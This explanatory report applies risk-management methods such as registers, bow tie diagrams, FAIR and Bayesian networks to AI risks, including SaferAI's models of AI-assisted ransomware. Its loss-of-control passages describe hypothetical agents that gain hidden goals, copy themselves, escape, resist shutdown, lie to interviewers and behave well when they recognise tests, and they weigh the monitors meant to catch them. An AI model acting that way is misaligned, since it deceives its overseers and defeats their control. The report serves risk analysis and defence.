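| Field | Chatbot leak | Hospital attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The identity check fails and customers see other people's claims | A gang disguises its requests and uses the model to disable hospitals | Training gives agents unintended goals, and they escape and resist shutdown |
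| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of product safety | Head of research |
| Rating | One in fifty a year with the check; moderate harm | Likely; severe harm | No agreed likelihood; harm beyond the top of the scale |
| Trigger | A customer reports seeing a stranger's records | Several linked accounts request pieces of an intrusion | An agent tries to copy itself or get around a restriction |
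| Key risk indicator | Wrong records shown to test accounts | Score on hacking tests | Scores on tests of self-copying and deception |
| Key control indicator | Share of false identities the check rejects | Share of disguised requests that monitoring catches | Share of staged escape attempts that the barriers stop |
| Response | Reduce, and transfer some of the cost | Reduce | Avoid until there is good evidence of control |
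| Reserve | Money for compensation and investigators | Staff on call to close accounts and warn hospitals | Time in the schedule for a long pause |
| Review | Monthly, and after any change to the chatbot | Before each release, then monthly | Throughout training, and before agents get more access |

The trigger for loss of control has to come early, because a reserve is of little use once the agents have escaped. Quinn and colleagues make a similar distinction between records that reveal a break-in afterwards and leading indicators, such as a rise in outsiders scanning the network. Campos and colleagues add that agents might escape during training, so the developer has to keep measuring even before there is a product to release. In the test case, however, the agents' goals go undetected, so the indicators would look fine and the head of research might take them as a reason to give the agents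 more access.

For this reason, Campos and colleagues want "assurance processes" to replace tests of dangerous abilities beyond a certain point. These processes would provide positive evidence that a model able to do great harm will not do it. One possible source of such evidence is interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that could give strong guarantees for a large language model, so an accurate entry for this risk would have left the control indicator largely blank.

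### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

The four standard responses suit the three cases very differently. Avoidance means giving up the activity that creates the risk. The insurer could do this cheaply by disconnecting the chatbot from the claims database and answering questions about claims by telephone. The developer in the hospital-attack case could refuse to sell its model, but the gang might subscribe to a competitor's instead.

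Quinn and colleagues think avoidance may be best where no affordable control brings a risk down to an acceptable level, provided the organisation also weighs the opportunity it gives up. The loss of control fits this description fairly well. The developer could avoid it by not building the agents or by not letting them work unsupervised. But the lost opportunity might be very large, and if rival companies carry on, the developer would avoid only its own contribution to the risk.

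Reducing the risk makes sense in all three cases. The insurer can test its identity check with false names. The developer can watch for groups of accounts whose requests fit together, and hospitals can keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. The developer can also reduce the risk of loss of control by restricting which machines the agents can reach and having separate systems monitor them. It would have much less evidence than the insurer that these measures worked, since it cannot learn from a series of real escapes.

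Insurance, the usual way to transfer risk, makes sense for the leak. A policy can cover compensation and legal fees, but Quinn and colleagues note that a company cannot transfer the loss of its customers' trust. A policy might also compensate bereaved families after the hospital attack, which would help them but would not prevent any deaths. If humans lost control of the agents, no payment could restore it, and the insurer itself might have collapsed.

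Acceptance is meant for risks already within tolerance, and even then the risk's owner keeps monitoring them. The insurer can reasonably accept a small remaining chance of a leak, since no identity check is perfect. A developer that accepts a remaining chance of an attack on hospitals, or of losing control of its AI, does so on behalf of people who were never consulted, so a manager's signature in the risk register is not enough to justify it.

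### Ten techniques from other industries

A register's quality depends on the analysis behind its entries. Koessler and Schuett chose their ten techniques from a list of more than 100, which they compiled from an international standard on risk assessment and methods from other industries. They excluded techniques that cover only business risks, neglect rare extreme events, or deal mainly with hardware faults or human slips in routine tasks. They favoured techniques that can handle complicated interactions, combine many people's views and give insight into the future. Because events that have never happened are hard to quantify, they mostly preferred qualitative methods.

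| Technique | What people do | Koessler and Schuett's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Work backwards from a bad event to its causes | Recommended |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
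| Delphi technique | Collect and combine experts' forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Draw a bad event between its causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Trace how the controls over a whole system could fail | Encouraged |
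| Checklists | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Several of these tools apply directly to loss of control. In a fishbone diagram, the head is the bad event and the bones are categories of causes. Koessler and Schuett suggest putting an AI takeover, or an agent that avoids shutdown during a test, at the head. Analysts then keep asking how that could happen. For example, a model might exploit a researcher's biases or act during a change of shift when nobody is watching.

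A bow tie diagram also shows controls, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. For a model that copies itself during training, the causes might include access to spare hardware, or a person the model has persuaded to help. Preventive controls include cutting the training computers off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. The consequences include copies that nobody can find or switch off, and reactive controls include automatic searches for copies. The diagram would make it easy to see if a developer had spent its whole budget on preventive controls.

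Both diagrams are quick to draw, but they assume that causes lead to effects in a straight line. Koessler and Schuett therefore consider them unsuitable for analysing feedback such as competition between developers, in which one company's haste makes the others hurry. STPA handles complexity better because it can find accidents in which every component works as designed. Its users list the actions that keep a system safe and ask how each could be missing, mistimed or wrong. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a researcher wrongly believes that a model is conscious and connects it to the internet to free it. But the method takes a long time to learn, and specialists disagree about whether it finds more hazards than older methods or just different ones.

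Koessler and Schuett consider the ten techniques "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic risks, so they want developers to add methods made for AI, especially tests of a model's capabilities and tendencies. There is also little evidence that the futures people imagine in scenario analysis come true, and the simulations common in cross-impact analysis focus on likely outcomes, so they may miss catastrophes. And a company can carry out an excellent assessment but ignore the results, which Koessler and Schuett point out is cheaper than acting on them.

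### Searching for risks on no list

Even careful analysis leaves unknown unknowns off the risk register. In *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Tyson Browning and R. V. Ramasesh argue that conventional risk management deals only with "known unknowns", the gaps in knowledge that people are aware of, and that many supposed unknown unknowns are "things no one has bothered to find out". Managers who feel behind schedule would rather start work than look for more problems. If Browning and Ramasesh are right, a more systematic search should put many of these risks on the register before they cause surprises.

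*Characterizing unknown unknowns* (Kim, 2012) offers one way to search for unforeseen risks. It starts with three reasons why a team may have failed to identify a risk: nobody has the knowledge, the knowledge exists but the team cannot get it, or somebody noticed the risk and the team ignored it.

Kim combines these three reasons with four "separations", borrowed from an engineering method for solving problems. A risk may be visible only in certain places, at certain times, under certain conditions, or at one level (the parts or the whole). This gives 3 × 4 = 12 ways to search for risks. For instance, a manager might ask which inaccessible risks appear only when several events interact. Kim also distinguishes unidentified events from unidentified consequences of familiar events, and uncertainty about whether something will occur from uncertainty about how much damage it will do. These two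 distinctions bring the total to 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 subcategories.

Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, describes a grid with more familiar headings. Along one side are six parts of a project: its intended result, the work process, the people, their tools, the goals and the surroundings. Along the other are six conditions that breed surprises:

- Complexity, or many parts that affect one another.
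- "Complicatedness", or how hard the project is for these particular people to understand.
- Rapid change.
- Vague information.
- "Mindlessness", such as relying too much on past experience.
- "Pathologies", such as a culture that punishes people who bring bad news.

Browning lists eleven tools for searching the resulting 36 squares. Some are analytical: breaking the project into parts, imagining scenarios, using checklists, having outsiders examine the plans and mining data from earlier projects. Others depend on people. Managers can hold long, open-ended interviews, follow up weak signals and communicate often. They can also let staff report bad news to their superiors, reward those who discover problems and teach staff to stay alert.

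### Trying the searches on loss of control

Kim's separations suggest good tests for the AI developer. Under "condition", it could check whether the agents behave differently when they seem to be unobserved. Under "time", it could test for new goals at intervals during training. Under "parts and whole", it could study thousands of agents working together, since they may cause harm as a group even if each is harmless alone. A team that tested each agent only once, alone, in an obvious test environment would have good reason to doubt its results.

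The three reasons for ignorance fit less well. The evidence of the agents' goals exists, in the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, so Kim would presumably call it inaccessible. In an ordinary project, the remedy for inaccessible information is to find the colleague or department that has it. Here no colleague has it, so the developer needs a scientific advance in interpretability, and the scheme does not indicate when one might come.

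Browning's grid draws attention to the company as well as the model. The developer might discover, where "people" meets "pathologies", that junior testers no longer report odd results because their reports delay releases. It might find, where "goals" meets "vague information", that nobody has written down what the agents should do when an instruction conflicts with a safety limit. Managers can correct these faults within a month. The grid is harder to apply to the agents, which belong in at least three rows because they do the research, serve as tools for it and help to build the next product.

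A reader of Browning's article objected that breaking a project into parts can miss accidents in which every part does what it should, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued. The reader recommended STPA, a method Leveson helped develop. Browning replied that the full version of the article's method pays particular attention to the relationships between parts, where many surprises begin. That reply is reasonable for a project whose members want to uncover problems, but some of the eleven tools depend on honest answers, and agents with hidden goals might give false ones in an interview. Mining old project data would not help much either, because no earlier project has ended in a permanent loss of control.

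Campos and colleagues recommend a search designed for AI, called open-ended red teaming, in which experts inside and outside the company probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. They might find that a new model can read very long documents. An assessment that considers only what the model learned in training would then be out of date, because users could supply dangerous knowledge in those documents. The developer would have to revise its assessment and its risk register.

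### Foreseeable, or only in hindsight?

Kim's evidence comes from three disasters: the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina (2005), the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2010) and the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant (2011). In Kim's analysis, none of them was a true unknown unknown, because some of the relevant knowledge existed beforehand. The owners of the Deepwater Horizon well rushed to finish it despite several signs of danger, and people at Fukushima ignored warnings. But Kim classified these disasters in hindsight, and left testing the scheme on real projects to future research.

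Another of Browning's readers objected to this reasoning, writing that people tend to "predict the past" by assuming that whatever happened must have been foreseeable. Browning agreed that there is a risk of becoming a "Monday morning quarterback", someone who criticises decisions with hindsight. But Browning answered that in many cases the important facts were clearly knowable, because somebody on the project knew them at the time. Those facts had never reached the person making the decision.

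That answers part of the objection, because a memo that an engineer wrote about a faulty part before an accident is not a product of hindsight. People may still exaggerate in hindsight how useful the memo was. Investigators search the files of failed projects and seldom count the equally alarming memos in projects that turned out well. A manager who receives 200 warnings cannot tell in advance which one will matter. To measure how much the grid or the 12 searches help, researchers would have to apply them to many projects before the outcomes were known, then record both the false alarms and the successes.

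### Ignored risks and indescribable ones

Loss of control is no longer an unknown unknown in the broad sense. Koessler and Schuett note that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. A developer that leaves loss of control out of its risk register has ignored a risk that people in its own industry have named. But some of the routes by which agents might escape may depend on abilities that no system yet has, and nobody can describe those routes today.

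To keep risks from being ignored, a company needs to change how it treats bad news. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good results can filter out so much information that senior managers see only a small part of what they need. They recommend anonymous channels for reporting problems, auditors who answer to the board, and a chief risk officer who challenges decisions but does not own any of the risks. Browning asks students which of two very similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none. Many executives, Browning says, wrongly choose the one with 100. If a developer punishes staff for long risk registers, they will list fewer risks.

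Browning advises keeping a general reserve for risks that no employee knows about and better reporting therefore cannot reveal. This reserve is separate from the money set aside for particular risks. Its size is partly guesswork, but it should be larger for more novel projects. One reader recalled an old study of chemical plants, in which starting up a near copy of an existing unit took about 10 per cent of the budget, while scaling up a prototype for the first time took about 50 per cent. By that standard, a developer training agents unlike any before them should keep a large reserve.

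Another approach is to prepare for effects without predicting their causes. A hospital that can run on paper records for three weeks is better protected against ransomware, floods and faults that nobody has imagined. The developer can do something similar by limiting what any agent can reach, whatever its goals turn out to be. A builder of chemical plants can spend its general reserve after something goes wrong, but if the loss would be permanent, the developer has to use its reserve beforehand, by increasing the agents' access in smaller steps and leaving enough time between them to investigate anything odd.

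## Can AI risk be put into numbers the way cyber losses are?

An estimate of the likely loss makes it easier to decide how much to keep in reserve, or whether a safeguard is worth its price. Security teams can get one from Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues describe as the most mature attempt so far to measure cyber risk the way insurers measure theirs. FAIR divides a loss into how often attacks occur, how likely each one is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. It uses "vulnerability" to mean the probability that an attack succeeds, not a weakness in a system.

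In a hypothetical example, a hospital group expects four ransomware attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack costs it $2 million. Its expected loss is 4 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $0.8 million a year. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, the expected loss becomes 6 × 0.15 × $2 million, or $1.8 million a year. The loss more than doubles because the two increases multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

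The expected loss is an average over many years, and the loss in any single year can be very different. With four attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the hospitals would avoid a successful attack in about two years out of three, but with six attempts at 15 per cent, they would do so in fewer than two years out of five.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so a FAIR analyst enters a probability distribution for each. The group might put attempts at two to eight a year, the success rate at 5 to 20 per cent, and the cost at $0.5 million to $6 million. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value at random from each distribution, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The expected loss can range from $50,000 a year, with every input at its lowest, to $9.6 million, with every input at its highest. The simulation shows how often such extremes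 occur and how likely the expected loss is to exceed, say, $3 million.

The hospital group can base most of these inputs on records of past attacks on its own or other hospitals. It has no such records for the two 50 per cent increases, which depend on what criminals can do with AI systems that may have been released last month.

### SaferAI's models of nine attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate such increases. The work came mainly from SaferAI, and the method has six steps:

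1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
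6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The factors are nearly the same as FAIR's, except that the method counts attackers and their attempts separately. AI could bring in new criminals or lead existing ones to make more attempts, and the police might respond differently to each change.

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a government's best hackers stealing missile designs. Two involve ransomware attacks, one on small and medium-sized companies and the other on large ones. Murray and colleagues put health care in the same group of targets as banks and shops, so these two scenarios come closest to the hospital attack. For simplicity, they measure all harm in dollars, though they acknowledge that cyber attacks can kill. Measured this way, the harm from the hospital attack would include the forty hospitals' ransoms and repair bills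 but not the patients' deaths.

The baseline for smaller companies looks like data but relies heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues estimated how many gangs of about ten professionals carry out one particular kind of attack. They started with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger groups, and assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the gangs targeted companies of the right size, which left 80, and that 40 per cent of those both stole and locked their victims' files, which left 32. Finally, they took 29 per cent as the share that got in through a software flaw, which left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

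Murray and colleagues' sources disagreed about what share of gangs both steal and lock files, and they chose 40 per cent because it was the most directly usable figure. One security company had found data theft in 96 per cent of the ransomware cases it analysed, which is not quite the same measure but would have given 22 gangs instead of ten. They estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The central figures give 2,000 attempts a year worldwide, and the ends of the ranges give 75 and 20,000, before accounting for any effect of AI.

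To estimate an attack's chance of success, they treated the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK database as steps and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had worked, so that the probabilities could be multiplied. In the baseline, the gang has a 60 per cent chance of getting in, 50 per cent of running its code, 70 per cent of gaining higher privileges, 65 per cent of spreading to other machines and 80 per cent of doing the final damage. About 11 attempts in 100 therefore succeed.

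Small improvements at every step compound. If AI raised each of the five probabilities by ten percentage points (again an invented figure), about 23 attempts in 100 would succeed, more than twice as many as before. A test that found only a modest improvement in each skill could therefore lead a developer to underestimate the risk of the whole attack.

### From test scores to crime rates

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two as key risk indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had rewarded people for finding. Many of the other benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, which bear little resemblance to a real break-in.

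Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates for the scenario about smaller companies, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. An estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again, in a version of the Delphi technique.

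Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked all the simulated answers for implausible values.

A hacking score is an awkward guide to crime because neither benchmark measures the factors the human experts discussed. Some thought the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business was financial rather than technical, since the LockBit group had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Others argued that a better hacker would not collect more ransoms, because payment depends on company policy and victims can call on professional negotiators. But they also discussed "nastier" attacks that could push ransoms much higher, in which criminals threaten to harm a hospital's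 patients.

Converting a system's score into a level of ability also requires a rough approximation. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, with AI models doing most of the ranking. The best system for which they had results had found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, so they counted up from the easiest task until adding another rank would take the total above 113. This gave 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. They therefore asked the experts to imagine a system that could solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the real one had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. It may still give a reasonable idea of overall ability, but a criminal who needs one particular skill will care which tasks the system can do.

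### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for the amateur invoice fraudster, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with writing personal emails and gathering information about victims. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so this result comes more from the simulated experts' general knowledge than from the benchmark scores. Expected damage was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve almost every task in both benchmarks, which Murray and colleagues call "saturated".

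No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts expected busier criminals to attract more police attention. There was also no clear sign that AI had helped ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones. If these findings are right, defenders cannot expect one countermeasure to offset most of the risk AI adds.

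The ranges around the results are very wide. For ransomware against smaller companies, the average increase from the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the values in the simulation, because a few enormous losses pulled it up. The human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because they had seen only current systems at work. The simulated experts' ranges showed no such trend, and their estimates sometimes put less danger on a more capable system.

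On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts could be wrong, but the other eight scenarios rest entirely on simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues warn that the totals may be too low.

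For espionage and for ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used 2025 AI. The explanation from the simulated experts was that unreliable tools would slow down or mislead skilled hackers, which is plausible. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if the estimated harm from a typical attack doesn't fall.

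Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the models can help compare risks and set priorities. Even the comparisons need care, because a quirk in how the simulated experts draw their ranges can change which scenario looks worse.

### When AI outgrows the tests

The top AI scores on both benchmarks were well below the maximum when Murray and colleagues chose them. On Cybench, GPT-4o had solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 per cent of the 37 tasks its developer tried. The best available BountyBench result was 12.5 per cent, though the public ranking did not include the newest systems. In the scenario of an attack on a large electricity company, the simulated experts consistently judged that AI at the time could not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins.

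Such a judgement applies only to the systems that existed when it was made, and the tests can also become outdated. Jackson and colleagues report that saturation is a growing problem for benchmarks in general. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, their scores are too close to show which system is stronger.

SaferAI's calculation accepts only Cybench and BountyBench tasks as inputs. For a system too capable for either benchmark to measure, an analyst would have to choose the highest setting, "saturated". That setting treats every system that can solve the hardest chosen tasks as equally dangerous, so a successor twice as capable would get the same risk estimate. The developer in the hospital attack would then be unable to measure any increase in risk from one model to the next when it most needed to.

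Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on welcomed a move towards testing AI systems on simulated computer networks, such as those of the UK government's AI Security Institute, because these are closer to real attacks than ordinary benchmarks. They saw benchmarks as evidence that an ability exists, not of how often people will use it or how much harm will follow. They also worried that developers might tune systems to the tests, and that systems might behave differently when they recognise a test. Simulated networks solve only some of these problems, since they can show whether a system can get through a company's defences but can't be used to predict how many gangs will try.

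### Asking experts for the total

Someone could skip the benchmarks, show cybersecurity experts a new AI system and everything it can do, and ask how much damage criminals will cause with it in a year. That might well give a better answer, because experts could allow for things the formula leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and a government may step in. The easiest victims may already have been robbed. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and don't link the number of attempts to the profit from an attack.

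Agreement on narrow questions can also hide disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose nine experts agree on every step of an attack but disagree widely about the yearly damage. They must then disagree about how the steps combine, or about something the steps omit. A model built only from their answers about the steps would replace that disagreement with its designer's formula, and the result would look more certain than it is.

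The case for narrow questions is that people find them easier to reason about and are more likely to interpret them the same way. If asked about "damage from this system", one expert may picture small companies losing their files while another pictures a power cut. A detailed model also lets people see where the risk comes from, which a hospital needs to know when choosing between better backups and faster software updates. Murray and colleagues add that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

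An organisation needs the detailed model to choose between safeguards, but it would be unwise to use it to judge whether the total risk is tolerable, because its formula leaves out the reactions of criminals, companies and governments. The organisation could get a separate estimate of the total and look for missing factors if the two figures differ widely. Nobody has yet compared the two totals for SaferAI's nine scenarios, so it is unclear which method is more accurate.

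### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. New evidence, such as a test result, updates the other probabilities. SaferAI uses these networks to represent single attacks. Jackson and colleagues compare that approach with another proposal from 2026, which several of them helped write. It uses a network to represent the wider system, including defences as well as attackers' abilities. That network calculates the probability that an AI-assisted threat crosses a set threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in release.

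For the hospital attack, such a network could include the share of hospitals with offline backups and the strength of the AI's refusals. SaferAI's risk models leave out refusals and assume that criminals have full use of the AI, because determined users could get around the safeguards of the time. That was reasonable in 2025, but it means the developer can't use these models to estimate the benefit of stronger refusals.

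The wider network has its own limits. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and an effect with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that experts struggle to supply good probabilities when there is little historical data.

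An invented example shows how such a network might handle loss of control. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent chance that training has given its agents harmful goals. Its test flags 80 per cent of agents with harmful goals and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the agents pass, the chance of harmful goals falls to about 2 per cent. But suppose agents with harmful goals can often recognise the test and behave well, so it flags only 20 per cent of them. Passing then lowers the chance only to 9 per cent.

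The arithmetic is correct both times. But the developer has to know how often its test would catch agents that are trying to pass, and it can't learn that from a pass. With the network, anyone who checked the calculation could at least see what the developer had assumed about that rate.

### Bands instead of points

Nuclear engineers also lacked catastrophes to learn from. Jackson and colleagues trace their modern approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, which broke a possible disaster into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. The method works best for systems made of parts whose failure rates engineers know or can measure.

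Modern AI is harder to divide into separate parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their version of the method therefore uses bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. It also covers many risks in modest detail rather than a few in depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

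Assessors work through four kinds of "aspect": the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings let it do (such as using the internet), and which parts of society it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They then look at pairs of aspects. An agent with expert knowledge of hacking may be fairly safe without internet access, and an agent with internet access may be fairly safe without that knowledge, but an agent with both could do more harm.

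Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider both harm from incompetence, such as the insurer's chatbot failing at its job, and harm from competence, such as the escaped agents succeeding at something nobody wanted. Ordinary testing is better at finding incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. Assessors trace each danger forwards from the AI system to the people it might hurt, and backwards from the harm to its possible causes. They record their evidence, assumptions and doubts at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

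Suppose, again with invented figures, that assessors put the yearly chance of a permanent loss of control between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the resulting deaths between one million and ten million. The expected deaths then lie between 1,000 and 100,000 a year. This hundredfold range could justify a large safety budget if even the lower figure is far above the expected deaths from the company's other risks. But it is too wide to show whether six months of safety work have halved the risk.

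A guess expressed as a probability band is still a guess. A band of one in 1,000 to one in 100, however carefully documented, is wrong if the true chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten. The method's advantage is that a critic can see which assumption produced the band and argue with it.

### Linked factors, missing baselines and validation

All these methods have problems that the workshop's 22 experts did not resolve. One is that risk factors are correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models treat them as independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten factors form 45, so estimating every link quickly becomes impractical.

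Treating the steps of an attack as independent can lead to a large error. For example, a hospital might face a five-step attack without knowing which AI system the gang has. Each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a strong system and 50 per cent with a weak one, and the hospital thinks the two equally likely. If an analyst uses the average of 70 per cent for every step and multiplies, the attack appears to succeed about 17 per cent of the time. Averaging the whole attack's success rate across the two systems gives the correct figure of 31 per cent, so the analyst has missed nearly half the risk.

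Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error. They run the calculation separately for each level of AI ability, and in each run of the simulation they take the estimates for every factor from the same expert, so an optimist's low estimates aren't mixed with a pessimist's high ones. The calculation still misses other links between factors, such as the effect of bigger ransoms on the number of gangs.

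To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, an analyst also needs a baseline of how often attacks succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become harder to find as criminals use AI in ways nobody can see, and reports of attacks often leave out whether AI was involved. Researchers can recruit volunteers, give half of them an AI system and compare the results, but only for attacks that they can safely stage. Murray and colleagues observe that researchers cannot hire a government's best hackers for a trial.

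The baseline may be zero for a new kind of attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen now. Analysts cannot multiply a baseline of zero by the factor at which AI raises the risk, so they have to estimate the number of future attacks from scratch, which is harder.

The most awkward problem is validation. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with later floods, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened and that the model is meant to prevent. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment might show whether novices with AI complete one step of an attack more often, and by how much.

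Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several different models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that backups would reduce it more than staff training, which would help a hospital that can afford only one. This shared result would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same benchmark or AI system for their estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that it is circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are, and worry that more capable ones may give biased answers.

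Many participants' models would also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' totals may therefore be lower bounds. A company or government can use a lower bound to establish that a risk exceeds its chosen limit, but not that the risk is within it.

### Which inputs exist for the three cases

The table shows what an analyst could use today for each test case.

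| Input | Chatbot leak | Hospital attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it begins | Records of conversations and of other companies' leaks | Partial records of past attacks, with few of the failures | No recorded case |
| Chance that it succeeds | Repeated tests of the identity check | Expert estimates for each step, and simulated networks | Staged escapes, which the agents may recognise as tests |
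| Size of the loss | Past compensation and repair bills | Ransoms and repair bills; SaferAI's models leave out deaths | Rough bands for deaths; no accepted price for a permanent loss |
| What AI adds | A comparison with the company's older website or telephone service | Benchmarks and trials with volunteers, against a fading baseline | Nothing to compare, since the danger comes from the AI itself |
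| Check against events | Possible within weeks | Partly possible, if investigators can tell what AI contributed | Possible only for parts of the estimate |

The insurer can produce its own data. If no wrong records appear in 1,000 realistic test conversations, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. With 10,000 customer conversations a day, that could still mean about 30 leaks a day, so the insurer should run more tests. If 100,000 test conversations are free of errors, the limit falls to about three leaks every ten days. The tests cost little, and the insurer can keep running them until the limit is low enough for its board.

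For the hospital attack, the numbers are good enough to compare some defences but poor at predicting the total. A hospital can estimate how much two-step login would reduce break-ins without knowing how many gangs there are. The AI developer has a harder job because it wants to know how many extra attacks its new model will cause across thousands of hospitals. It would have to combine uncertain figures for criminals, safeguards and defences. It should publish the whole range of estimates, since a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

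For loss of control, the lack of past cases is very weak evidence of safety. Three years without a catastrophe would be 97 per cent likely if the annual chance were one in 100, and 99.97 per cent likely if it were one in 10,000. Those three years would therefore barely help distinguish between the two, though one risk is a hundred times the other. The developer can still measure smaller things, such as how often its monitoring catches a staged escape. It could put those results into a network or a band, but the figure for the whole catastrophe would rest mostly on judgement.

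## What have the borrowed frameworks improved in practice?

Murray (2025) argues in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* that AI developers would manage their largest risks better by borrowing practices from other industries, even if they cannot calculate those risks. In banks, each type of risk has one owner, and the owners meet regularly as a committee to discuss new threats. Large companies also have both internal and external auditors. Murray expects the same arrangements to help AI developers react faster and catch weaknesses in time.

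Supporters of borrowing these frameworks hope for named risk owners, a common vocabulary, results that outsiders can compare and audit, and earlier warning of gaps. Murray supports the case with analogies, not measurements, so evidence of practical improvement has to come from what AI companies have written and done.

### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

Much of that evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study that SaferAI published in December 2025 and later revised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The companies had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Six other companies made the same promise but had not published one.

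The 65 criteria come from Campos and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent average 34 per cent overall.

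That was the highest score among the twelve companies. OpenAI followed with 33 per cent, the median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
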